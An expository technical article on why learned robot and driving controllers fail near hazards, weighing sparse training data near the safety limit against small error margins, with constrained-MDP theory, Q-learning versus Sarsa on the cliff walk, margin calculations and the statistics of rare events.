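# Why Learned Controllers Fail Near Hazards That Their Training Data Rarely Cover

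## Policies, hazards and the data that controllers learn from

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that steers a robot, a car or a simulated agent and that acquired its behaviour through training instead of hand-written rules. Such controllers walk up stairs, drive in traffic and stack objects on tables, mostly without trouble. According to one explanation, their remaining failures occur mainly near hazards, because reward draws the controller toward the limit of what is safe, where it has few training examples.

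A rival explanation is that controllers fail near hazards because there is little room for error, so a mistake that would be harmless in open space ends in a fall or a collision. This can happen even when the training data covers hazards well. More data would fix failures caused by too few examples, but it might not fix these.

### A robot on a staircase

ANYbotics, a company in Zürich, builds four-legged robots that climb stairs. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains them. The robot's state is everything about it and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including joint angles, speed, body tilt and the height of the next step. Sensors measure part of this state. Many times a second, the controller takes the latest measurements and returns an action, here a command to the legs. The learned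 rule that maps observations to actions is the controller's policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$.

Each action moves the robot and so changes what it measures next, which is why *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) treats physical interaction as a closed loop. In a closed-loop test, the controller's own actions determine what it sees next, so scoring its answers to a recorded video does not qualify. Because of this loop, each policy has its own state distribution, which is how often each state occurs when that policy runs, and this may differ from the distribution in the training data.

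Reward is a number that the designers assign to each step. The ANYbotics robot receives it for holding the commanded speed and turning rate. A hazard is a state or event to avoid, such as a fall. Designers can subtract points from the reward when a hazard occurs, or they can track hazards separately with a safety cost. Ovinnikov and colleagues do both. Their reward penalizes falls and collisions, and a separate cost accrues when the torso tilts by more than 60 degrees, when part of a leg folds to within 35 centimetres of the body's reference point, or when a thigh or shank touches something with a force above one newton.

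Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual form of a task with safety limits. For a single cost it reads

$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d.$$

Here $R(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward, $C(\pi)$ is its expected total safety cost, and $d$ is the cost budget, the highest expected cost that the task permits. The constraint boundary separates permitted from forbidden behaviour. On the staircase it is the edge of a step, at a measurable distance from the foot, but in the formula it is the point at which $C(\pi)$ equals $d$, so a policy can be exactly at the boundary while spending most of its time far from any edge. Because $C(\pi)$ is an average, it can be low even when a few runs are very bad. Some methods therefore track upper-tail risk, the average of the worst few per cent of predicted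 outcomes, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

A near-hazard state is one from which the robot can reach the hazard within a few steps, such as when its shin is about to strike a stair. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) call these danger states. They point out that the idea makes sense only because physical change is gradual. For example, a parked car is not underwater a second later.

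### Where the data come from

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy recorded expert actions by supervised learning. The data $\mathcal{D}$ are pairs of a state and the action that the expert took in it, and training adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to make its average error $\ell$ on those pairs small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(\pi_\theta(s), a)\big].$$

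Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Small Mistakes Matter* that every recorded state counts equally in this average, whether a mistake there would be harmless or would ruin the task. How much the policy can learn about danger therefore depends on how many dangerous states the expert recorded, and a good expert records very few.

An early case is ALVINN, a network that learned to steer a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University from about five minutes of human driving. The driver keeps to the middle of the road, as Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, observed, so the recording never shows how to steer back after straying. One small drift can then lead to further errors. (His remedy was to shift each camera image sideways in software, into 14 extra views, and to correct the steering direction to match.)

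Modern recordings have the same gap on a larger scale. Widely used driving datasets such as nuScenes and NAVSIM consist almost entirely of collision-free driving. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) adds that drivers resolve most conflicts before they escalate, so even the risky moments in the logs nearly always end safely. The study tested how this affects Vista and GEM, two video models that predict how a driving scene will continue. Given dashcam images taken shortly before real crashes, the models often generated a future with no crash. Vista and GEM are not controllers themselves, but a controller that used them to compare manoeuvres could rate a dangerous one as safe.

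In robot manipulation, the way researchers handle data widens the gap in hazard coverage. They frequently discard failed and near-failed runs or label them only coarsely, according to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026). *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a competition entry, reports that the demonstrations contained almost no recoveries, although a single failed grasp ended many episodes. Collecting more full demonstrations from experts does not close the gap because, as *RaC* (2025) notes, they favour the best trajectories and leave failure states under-covered.

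Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The policy generates its own data, and early in training its many failures supply plenty of near-hazard experience. *Learning From Failures* (2026) describes short failed attempts at robot control as so common at this stage that they can bias learning for the worse.

The supply shrinks later, partly because designers usually end an episode, a single run of the task, at the failure. The legged robot in *PROOF* (2026) starts over when its body tilts by more than 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees), when its base touches something with more than 5 newtons of force, or when 20 seconds are up. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ends a run at a fall to avoid exploring states from which the robot cannot recover, and *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains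 simulated animals, reports that the practice saves samples. Early termination removes only the data that would come after the fall. The steps just before it are still recorded, though each run contains only a few of them.

As a policy improves, it meets some hazards less often, but it can also meet hazards that a worse policy never reached. *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counted the reasons training runs ended. At first, most ended because the foot and the board had drifted apart or the robot had twisted sideways, and both counts soon fell. As the robot travelled farther, it became more common for runs to end because the board left the permitted area.

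Lipton and colleagues describe how this affects a learner that draws its training examples from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Once old catastrophes have dropped out of the buffer, nothing in the data discourages the policy from repeating them. Keeping all past experience does not solve the problem, because states the policy no longer visits eventually make up a negligible share of the buffer. When trial and error on the real machine is too costly, the policy may have to learn from an existing system's logs, in which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues expect safety violations to be very rare.

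Even a small share of a large dataset can contain many examples. Ovinnikov and colleagues train on 589,824,000 simulated steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a run lasts 20 seconds at 50 steps a second, that one run in twenty contains a stumble, and that the stumble lasts half a second. Stumbles then make up one step in 800, or more than 700,000 steps in total. Data are thin in a region of states when there are few training examples relative to what a controller needs to act well there. Seven hundred thousand steps may be plenty for one dry staircase but too few for every combination of stair, speed and slippery surface.

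### The claim and its rival

The claim about failures near hazards has three links:

1. Reward draws the policy toward the limit.
2. The training data are thin there.
3. The policy's errors are therefore larger there, and they do more harm.

Maximizing reward can lead an agent close to a hazard. In a classroom example from Drake University's *RL q learning*, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 points for stepping off. The best path runs right along the edge, and Q-learning, a standard algorithm, finds it. Cost limits have a similar effect. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if such a limit rules out the policy that would otherwise earn the most reward, the best permitted policy goes right up to the limit.

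If reward draws an agent to the edge, the agent spends much of its time there. A reinforcement learner trains on the states it visits, so it ought to have plenty of data from the edge, which seems to conflict with the claim that training data rarely cover states near hazards. The claim can still hold if the rarely covered states are those just off the usual path, where the foot has already slipped, or if the data come from somebody else, such as an expert who kept farther away. Lipton and colleagues assume that the best policy rarely or never enters danger states, which is the reverse of what happens on the cliff. Both descriptions fit some tasks, so it matters which kind of task an experiment used.

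The rival explanation is that controllers fail near hazards because the margin there is small. The margin is how much error a controller can make in a given state before it reaches the hazard. Failures would therefore cluster near a cliff even if the policy were equally accurate everywhere. The grid shows this almost exactly. During training, the Q-learning agent takes a random action one time in ten in every cell. Along the edge, one of the four possible moves leads over the cliff, so the agent falls about once in 40 steps. One row further in, no single move can take it over. The falls come from the random moves and not from thin data, since the algorithm has learned the values of the best policy. A second algorithm, Sarsa, accounts for the random moves and learns a longer path away from the edge.

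Margin depends on the body and the terrain, and it can be calculated before any policy exists. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, calculated it for two simple models of a running leg in which the only decision per stride is the angle at which the foot lands. They call a state viable if some sequence of actions avoids failure forever, and they mapped which actions in each state keep the runner viable. A straight springy leg and a leg with a springy knee had the same viable states, but the kneed leg had a 36 per cent larger set of safe combinations of state and action. No policy can guarantee that the straight leg avoids failure if errors in the landing angle may exceed 10.75 degrees, whereas the kneed leg allows errors of up to 20 degrees.

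A related idea appears in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022), which calls a state non-critical if a large set of actions there is good enough. Ciftci and colleagues put a number on criticality for policies that already exist:

$$\kappa(s) = \max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} \big[F(s, a^{*}+\delta) - F(s, a^{*})\big],$$

where $a^{*}$ is the expert's action, $\delta$ an error no larger than $\epsilon$, and $F$ a learned score that rises with the chance of failure. The hazard in their tasks is mild, a dropped cube or a missed nail, but the logic carries over. They then disturbed simulated robot arms at different moments, with the same limit on the size of the error. On cube stacking, disturbing roughly the most critical 5 per cent of steps cut the success rate by 13 percentage points, against 6 points for the same share of steps at random. On hammering,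 with 10 per cent of steps, the figures were 20 and 1. Similar errors did very unequal harm, which is all that the rival explanation needs. The errors had to point in a bad direction, though: random noise within the same limit at the critical steps cost 3 points at most.

Ciftci and colleagues also prove a bound that shows how the two explanations combine. If errors are small and the expert's action is locally the best one, then the performance that a cloned policy loses relative to the expert is, up to smaller terms, at most proportional to

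$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_E}\big[\kappa(s)\,\lVert \pi(s)-\pi_E(s)\rVert^2\big],$$

an average over the states that the expert $\pi_E$ visits. A small margin raises $\kappa(s)$. Thin data raise the squared error beside it. Where both are present they multiply, so nothing forces a choice of one explanation for every failure.

### Telling thin data from small margin

Thin data and the margin would both produce failures near the hazard, so where failures happen cannot show which is the cause. An experiment can separate them by changing the data while keeping the reward, the task and the learning method fixed. If failures near the hazard drop once the learner gets more examples from there, thin data were part of the cause. If they do not drop, the margin becomes the more likely explanation. The experiment must also measure how often the policy goes near the hazard, because the extra examples may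 simply teach it to keep away.

Ciftci and colleagues used a design close to this one. They kept the same demonstrations but reweighted them so that critical states appeared more often in training, then trained new policies. On cube stacking, the plain cloned policy tended to make its larger errors at critical states, and reweighting raised success over 100 runs from 68 to 91 per cent. On peg insertion, they found no such concentration of errors, and success hardly changed, going from 26 to 25 per cent. The peg policy therefore failed about three-quarters of the time even though its errors were not especially large at critical states, much as the margin explanation predicts.

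Adding data can greatly improve a learned controller's performance. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), robots had to recover from failed starting positions, and policies trained only on normal demonstrations did not solve the task. Policies trained on 50 successful robot runs and 300 human recoveries had an average success rate of 8.8 per cent, and adding 50 robot recoveries raised it to 71.2 per cent. The added recoveries came from the same family of failures as the test, so this is a favourable case. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, also saw fewer failures when they trained a safety filter, which corrects unsafe commands, for a racing car on trajectories that barely avoid a violation.

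Training on fewer hazardous examples does not always make a controller fail. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) retrained its method, FOCAL, on only the fifth of the recorded runs with the lowest safety cost. The new policies stayed within the cost limit on every task, though they generally earned less reward. One likely reason is that FOCAL keeps its policies close to recorded behaviour, which was mostly safe in these runs. The runs also still contained some violations. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), which uses a driving simulator, describes a cloned policy that steered back from deviations far larger than the 0.25 metres and 3 degrees in its demonstrations. This is an informal observation with no measured success rate, but it shows that a policy can sometimes recover from situations missing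 from its training data.

Ovinnikov and colleagues use a cleaner design that changes only the curriculum, the rule for which training situations a learner encounters and how often. They guide the curriculum with a safety critic, a learned model that predicts future safety cost from the current state.

Other kinds of evidence each address one link in the explanation. Mathematics and toy simulations can show why a policy ends up at the limit and why it learns rare states badly. Stress tests and the record of driverless cars show where trained controllers fail. Trials that change the training data test the cause most directly. Trials of conservatism, meaning any method that gives up some reward to stay away from hazards or poorly known states, test the effect of keeping a larger margin.

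## Mathematical reasons why the best policy sits at the limit

The claim's first link, that reward draws a policy toward the limit, has an exact version for tasks with a cost budget. The standard model of such a task is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution of starting states, a reward $r(s,a)$, a safety cost $c(s,a)$ and a budget $d$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. A policy's total reward and total cost are then

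$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the task, as before, is to maximize $R(\pi)$ subject to $C(\pi)\le d$.

### The boundary theorem

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states the result for tasks with finitely many states and actions. If at least one policy stays within the budget, but every policy that maximizes reward when the budget is ignored exceeds it, then every best policy within the budget uses all of it, so $C(\pi)=d$.

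The proof mixes two policies. Suppose that policy $A$ is a best permitted policy and leaves some of the budget unused. Let $B$ be a policy that earns the most reward when there is no limit. $B$ must earn more than $A$, because otherwise $A$ would itself be an unconstrained optimum within the budget, which the theorem assumes does not exist. Now toss a biased coin before each run, and use $B$ with probability $p$ and $A$ otherwise. Expected reward and expected cost both mix in proportion:

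$$R=(1-p)R(A)+pR(B),\qquad C=(1-p)C(A)+pC(B).$$

For any $p$ above zero, the mixture has a higher average reward than $A$ alone. It also stays within the budget as long as $p\le \frac{d-C(A)}{C(B)-C(A)}$. This bound is positive, so some permitted mixture is better than $A$, and $A$ was not the best permitted policy. For example, suppose $A$ has a reward of 60 and a cost of 10, $B$ has a reward of 100 and a cost of 50, and the budget is 25. Using $B$ in 37.5 per cent of runs gives an average reward of 75 at an average cost of exactly 25.

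A policy in the theorem's sense chooses its action from the current state alone, so a coin toss before each run is not quite such a policy. An ordinary policy can replace the coin toss, as the occupancy measure shows. This measure records the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action. Reward and cost are both linear in these shares, and the possible sets of shares form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Any point between the shares of $A$ and those of $B$ therefore belongs to an ordinary policy too. Finding the best policy becomes a linear program, in which the budget cuts the solid with a flat plane. If the highest-reward points all lie beyond the cut, the best remaining point lies on it. The paper takes this method from Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity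 for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024), which also follows Altman, notes that the best policy may have to choose some actions at random.

An older version of this result covers long-run averages instead of discounted totals. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved that the best policy is either deterministic or equivalent to choosing between two deterministic policies with a biased coin at every step. They warn that the coin's bias does not give the proportions in which the two policies' long-run behaviours mix, because switching in the middle of a run changes which states come next. Their proof needs only continuity. As the bias moves from one policy to the other, the cost changes continuously from below the limit to above it, so some bias meets the limit exactly. They later found that a single constraint requires randomizing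 in at most one state, so the best policy can meet the limit exactly while being deterministic everywhere else. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* extends this to at most $K$ states for $K$ constraints.

For a neural network, the theorem holds if the network can represent a policy as good as the best permitted one. The best settings for a smaller network may lie inside the limit.

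### How learning algorithms track the limit

Most algorithms for this problem turn the limit into a price. They train the policy to maximize

$$R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ is what the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a learned price of violation. When the measured cost exceeds $d$, the algorithm raises $\lambda$, and when the cost falls below $d$, it lowers $\lambda$ again. Because of the second rule, a cautious policy does not stay cautious. Its price falls until either the policy has moved back toward the limit or the price is zero.

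At the optimum, $\lambda$ measures how much reward would rise if the cost limit were raised by one unit. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* that stricter limits usually reduce reward. They train a single policy that takes the limit as an input, so that a car, for example, could use one limit on an empty highway and another in a crowded city. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) adjust $\lambda$ after training, raising or lowering it after each episode according to the cost the agent incurred. With this adjustment, mean cost was lower in all five of their test environments than for the same kind of policy without it, and final reward was lower in four.

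Multiplier methods do not settle smoothly at the limit. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed policy, the exact best response of the multiplier $\lambda$ jumps from zero to its maximum as the mean cost crosses the limit. Gradual updates avoid the jump but can oscillate, because the multiplier and the policy keep changing in response to each other. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats this as a feedback-control problem and estimates the disturbances that push cost away from its target. Yu and colleagues instead make the response continuous. Their penalty depends on the mean cost plus a second average of cost that gives more weight to high-reward runs, so it can start before the policy breaks the limit. If all runs had the same cost, it would start at half the limit.

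Trained policies can end up on either side of the limit. The boundary-seeking method splits each update into two parts. One part raises reward while leaving cost unchanged to first order, and the other pushes cost toward the limit $d$ from whichever side it is on. On SafetyPointGoal1-v0, a simulated navigation task in Safety-Gymnasium, this method kept its cost near the limit and earned more reward than two earlier methods, CRPO and ESPO, whose costs settled well below the limit. Results from one task don't establish a general ranking of the methods, but they show that ordinary training can stop short of the limit even when moving closer would increase reward.

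Other algorithms overshoot the limit. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested a multiplier method on a simulated task called FormulaOne-L2 with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35, and the final cost exceeded the limit each time. It was 33.8 with a limit of 15 and 40.7 with a limit of 25. Two of the three settings had only one training run each.

### Expected cost is not distance

The theorem's limit is on *expected cost*, so it doesn't determine the distance to a physical edge or the cost of any single run. In the coin-toss example above, no run needs to cost 25. If every run of $A$ costs 10 and every run of $B$ costs 50, then 37.5 per cent of runs cost twice the budget, even though the average is exactly 25.

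Training can hide failures in the same way. The agents in *Learning When to Act* (2026) decide how long to wait before their next control action. The final policies for a simulated quadrotor, trained with a multiplier method and a budget of 0.01, had a hard-violation rate of 59 per cent. In a pole-balancing task, the best saved policy had almost no hard violations, but episodes under the final policies often ended early, and the average-cost signal did not reflect this failure.

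Designers can also limit physical quantities at every step. *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) did this for a four-legged robot, with limits on joint torque, joint speed and body tilt, among others. During training, a violation may end the run at once, and larger violations are more likely to do so. The policy therefore cannot make up for a violation by being careful later. The policy trained this way violated the limit it broke most often in 0.50 per cent of simulated steps, compared with 1.9 per cent for a policy trained with ordinary reward penalties instead and 53.4 per cent for one trained with neither. The policy trained with neither also followed the commanded speed less accurately and could handle only easier terrain, so the violations did not improve its walking. Kordos and colleagues say that it had learned to exploit the simulator.

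A policy can also take an agent right beside a physical hazard while staying well within its cost budget. On the cliff-side grid from the previous section, the agent walks along the edge because the shortest route runs there. It never falls if it never makes a random move. If cost is the number of falls, the agent's cost is then zero, so the boundary theorem does not explain its choice of route.

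### Why Q-learning walks the edge and Sarsa does not

The cliff walk comes from the section *Q-learning* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. Both algorithms in the example keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, which yields reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, they move the estimate toward a target:

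$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

The Q-learning target takes the maximum over all actions $a'$ available in the new state, while the Sarsa target uses the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes next, which is sometimes random. In a cell beside the cliff, one move is disastrous. That move doesn't affect the maximum, so Q-learning values the cell as if the agent would never step off the cliff, whereas Sarsa's estimate includes the times it does so at random.

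At one fall in about 40 steps and 100 points lost per fall, each step beside the cliff carries an expected loss of 2.5 points, on top of the 1 point lost on every step. Over ten such steps, the expected loss from falls is 25 points. Walking one row further from the cliff adds two steps and so loses only 2 more points, which makes the detour much the better route for an agent that slips this often. The edge becomes the better route once fewer than about 0.8 per cent of moves are random. This rough estimate leaves out the trip back to the start after a fall and the small risk of slipping twice in a row.

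Sutton and Barto report that Q-learning collects less reward than Sarsa during training. If the random moves gradually disappear, both algorithms converge to the path along the edge, so Sarsa stays away from the edge only because of its own random moves.

*On-Policy Learning*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives an example of this switch. From the starting state, an agent can go right, or go up toward a state where random moves are very dangerous. When 20 per cent of its moves are random, Sarsa estimates a value of 9.27 for going right and 7.90 for going up, so the agent goes right. At 10 per cent, the values are 13.04 and 13.95, so it goes up. The hazard is the same in both cases, but the riskier route becomes the better one when the agent makes fewer random moves.

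### How much margin is worth paying for

The same trade-off can be worked out for distance. Suppose a robot walks beside a drop and can choose its margin $m$, the distance in metres between its intended path and the edge. Each metre of margin costs 1 point, for instance in extra travel, and a fall costs 1,000. The robot's sideways error is normally distributed around the intended path with standard deviation $\sigma=0.1$ m, and it falls if it strays more than $m$ toward the edge. Its expected loss is

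$$L(m)=m+1000\,\big[1-\Phi(m/\sigma)\big],$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. At the best margin, one more centimetre would cost as much in travel as it would save in falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1000}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)=1,\qquad m^{*}=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1000}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. For $\sigma=0.1$ m the best margin is about 0.41 m, and the chance of a fall is about 2 in 100,000.

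Now suppose the robot's error near the edge is really 0.2 m, perhaps because the ground there is loose and the training data contained little of it. The robot still walks 0.41 m from the drop, but its chance of a fall is now about 2 in 100, roughly 900 times higher. The table repeats the calculation for a more precise and a less precise robot.

| Error that the robot plans for | Best margin | Chance of a fall if the plan is right | Chance of a fall if the error is twice as large |
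|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 0.21 m | 1.1 in 100,000 | 1.7 in 100 |
| 0.1 m | 0.41 m | 2.3 in 100,000 | 2.1 in 100 |
| 0.2 m | 0.78 m | 4.8 in 100,000 | 2.6 in 100 |

A more precise robot should walk closer to the edge, but it loses most of its safety if its error there is twice what it planned for. At a margin of 0.41 m, doubling the error raises the expected loss from 0.43 to 21.3 points. By contrast, a robot that plans for an error of 0.2 m when the true figure is 0.1 m walks 0.78 m from the edge and loses only about 0.35 points compared with the best choice. This asymmetry is the basic argument for methods that widen the margin.

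The calculation also shows why experiments with extra training data are harder to interpret. Suppose the extra data halve the robot's error, from 0.1 to 0.05 m. Falls practically disappear if the robot keeps its old path, but if it replans, it moves closer to the hazard, to 0.21 m, and its chance of a fall only halves. Better accuracy near the hazard may therefore mostly increase reward, even where sparse data caused the original errors.

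A cost budget leads to the same kind of answer as a penalty. If the 1,000-point penalty is replaced by a requirement that the robot fall in at most 1 pass in 1,000, staying farther from the edge still reduces reward, so the best permitted path is the closest one that meets the limit, 0.31 m from the edge. The matching multiplier is about 30, so a penalty of about 30 points per fall would have led to the same path. In this task, a limit on expected cost fixes a physical distance because a single number determines both. On a staircase, with many edges and many ways to fall, a robot could meet the same limit while taking its risks in very different places.

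### When the best policy stays away

The best policy need not sit at the limit when the constraint does not bind. If the policy that would earn the most reward already stays within the budget, it is the best policy, and the multiplier $\lambda$ is zero. Beutler and Ross handle this case separately because their main theorem does not apply. For example, a robot that delivers parcels across a wide hall gains nothing by using up its allowance for approaching the stairs. The boundary-seeking update is a poor choice in this case because it pushes cost up toward $d$ whether or not doing so increases reward.

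Even where the limit binds overall, a particular policy may gain nothing by moving closer. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes this precise for small changes. Let $g_r$ and $g_c$ be the directions in which the network's settings raise reward and cost fastest. Using up a fraction $\beta$ of the unused budget then changes reward by approximately

$$\beta\,\big(d-C(\pi)\big)\,\frac{\langle g_r,g_c\rangle}{\lVert g_c\rVert^{2}}.$$

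The change is positive only if the two directions point partly the same way, so that reward rises toward the hazard. For example, on the simulated hill in Lipton and colleagues' Adventure Seeker, the agent gets more reward the higher it climbs, but the slope ends in a drop. Elsewhere, reward and safety can improve together. Yu and colleagues tested their method in 18 settings of HASARD, a benchmark where the agent has a first-person view. In four settings, the method earned more reward than the human baseline with a lower safety cost, so the human players had not reached the best trade-off between the two.

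A large enough penalty for failure also keeps the best policy away from the edge, but the margin grows slowly. In the example of the drop, raising the penalty for a fall from 1,000 to 1,000,000 points moves the best path from 0.41 m to only 0.55 m, because a normal distribution gives large errors almost no probability. If the true standard deviation of the error is 0.2 m, a robot at 0.55 m still falls about 3 times in 1,000. The penalty has more effect when large errors are more common. Under a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation but heavier tails, the same increase moves the best path from 0.63 m to 1.12 m. The right distance therefore depends heavily on how often the robot makes its largest and rarest errors, and a small sample of steps near the edge may not contain any of them.

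## Statistical reasons why rare states are learned badly

The previous section took a robot's error near a drop as given. Training determines that error, and most training methods minimize a loss averaged over all examples. Suppose the loss on each example runs from 0 (right) to 1 (completely wrong), and a driving policy always mishandles one situation that makes up one example in a million. That situation adds at most 0.000001 to the average loss. If the loss on everything else averages 0.01, reducing it by one part in 10,000 lowers the overall average as much as solving the rare situation completely.

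A network that can get everything right doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy in the rare situation for accuracy in common ones, because the lowest possible average error requires both. But training usually stops before reaching that point, and until then the common examples dominate almost every adjustment. The data may also lack the rare situation entirely. If it occurs about once in a million examples, a random sample of 100,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

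*Mining the Long Tail* (2025) describes driving straight as overwhelmingly common in driving logs, while actions such as emergency braking and sharp evasive turns are rare. The study scores each moment by how rare the driver's action is, then uses the 95th percentile of those scores as the score for the whole scene. Training can then favour scenes with an unusual manoeuvre and include the lead-up to it.

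Designers can also assign a larger loss to mistakes in rare situations. With a loss of 10,000 instead of 1, the one-in-a-million situation would contribute 0.01 to the average, as much as all ordinary driving. But the situation would still come up just as rarely in training, so the training signal would be noisy.

### The curse of rarity

Training adjusts a network by following a gradient, which gives the rate at which the objective changes with each of the network's settings. Computing the gradient over all possible data is impractical, so training estimates it from a batch, a random sample of examples. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, analyse how noisy this estimate is when only a few examples matter. They divide all examples into critical events $B$ and ordinary events $A$. If critical events occur with frequency $p$, their rarity is

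$$r=-\log_{10}p,$$

so an event that makes up one example in 100,000 has a rarity of 5.

Let $Y_i$ be the gradient from example $X_i$ for one of the network's settings. Liu and Feng compare two estimates from the same batch of $n$ examples:

$$\tilde\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i,\qquad \hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i\,\mathbb{1}_B(X_i).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}_B$ is 1 for a critical event and 0 otherwise, so $\hat\mu$ ignores ordinary examples. The theorem assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mathbb{1}_A]=0$, and that squared gradients are on average as large in critical events as in the data overall, $\mathbb{E}[Y^2\mathbb{1}_B]=p\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$. Both estimates then have the correct mean, but

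$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\mu)\ \ge\ 10^{r}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu).$$

The proof takes one line. Write $m$ for the true mean gradient. By the first assumption all of $m$ comes from critical events, so $\mathbb{E}[Y\mathbb{1}_B]=m$ as well. For a single example,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\mathbb{1}_B)=p\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2]-m^2\ \le\ p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[Y^2]-m^2\big)=p\,\mathrm{Var}(Y),$$

because $m^2$ is at least as large as $p\,m^2$. Averaging over $n$ independent examples divides both variances by $n$, and $1/p$ is $10^r$.

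Liu and Feng call this growth exponential in the rarity, but rarity here is a logarithm, so the factor is only inversely proportional to frequency. An event that happens a tenth as often has a factor ten times larger. Their earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), writes the factor directly as one over the frequency.

Suppose $r=5$, each batch has 1,000 examples, and every gradient has size 1. The gradient is always $+1$ in critical events, while in ordinary events $+1$ and $-1$ are about equally common and cancel on average. The true mean gradient is 0.00001. The batch estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.03, more than 3,000 times the true mean, and 99 batches in 100 contain no critical event. Training would have to average over 10 billion examples, or 10 million batches, to reduce the standard deviation to the size of the true mean. If training ignored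 the ordinary examples, it would need only 100,000 examples, which contain one critical event on average. It would still have to collect all 100,000 unless a simulator could produce critical events directly.

In this example, the variance of the ordinary estimate is 0.001 however rare the events are. Liu and Feng expect this variance to grow as events become rarer, provided that the variance of $\hat\mu$ does not shrink as fast as the events' probability. When gradients have a fixed size, the variance of $\hat\mu$ does shrink that fast, so the problem is that the signal weakens while the noise stays the same.

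The number of examples needed here is $1/p^2$, which rises steeply as states become rarer. If stumbles make up one step in 800, as in the earlier illustration of the ANYbotics robot, 640,000 steps are enough, about a thousandth of the simulated steps in its training. Driving is often much harder. Liu and Feng say that safety-critical perception tasks often have imbalances above a million to one, while existing methods for rebalancing data usually handle imbalances below a thousand to one.

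### How well the assumptions hold

The assumption about ordinary data fits Liu and Feng's example task, which is training simulated traffic to provoke crashes to test a driverless car. A stretch in which cars merely follow one another usually contains no information about how to provoke a crash. The assumption fits less well when a policy is learning to drive from scratch, because ordinary lane keeping teaches it to steer. Liu and Feng say the ordinary contribution need not be zero, as long as it is far smaller than the critical one. That is still demanding, because the critical contribution is itself tiny. In the example, the ordinary gradients would have to average well below 0.00001.

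The assumption about gradient size is most plausible at the start of training, when the network's weights are random. Once a policy has learned ordinary driving, its gradients are small in ordinary driving and larger in the critical events it mishandles. If the average squared gradient in critical events is $k$ times the overall average, the same proof gives a factor of $10^r/k$, as long as $k$ is at most $10^r$. With $r=5$ and critical gradients typically 100 times the overall size, $k$ is 10,000 and the guaranteed factor drops from 100,000 to 10. The theorem is therefore weak for a policy that drives well in general but fails near hazards, which is the kind the claim describes.

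What counts as critical also matters. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone may not be enough to train a driving policy, which also needs near-misses to learn which actions prevent a crash as well as which ones cause it. Not every moment of a crash recording is critical, since the early part may be uneventful.
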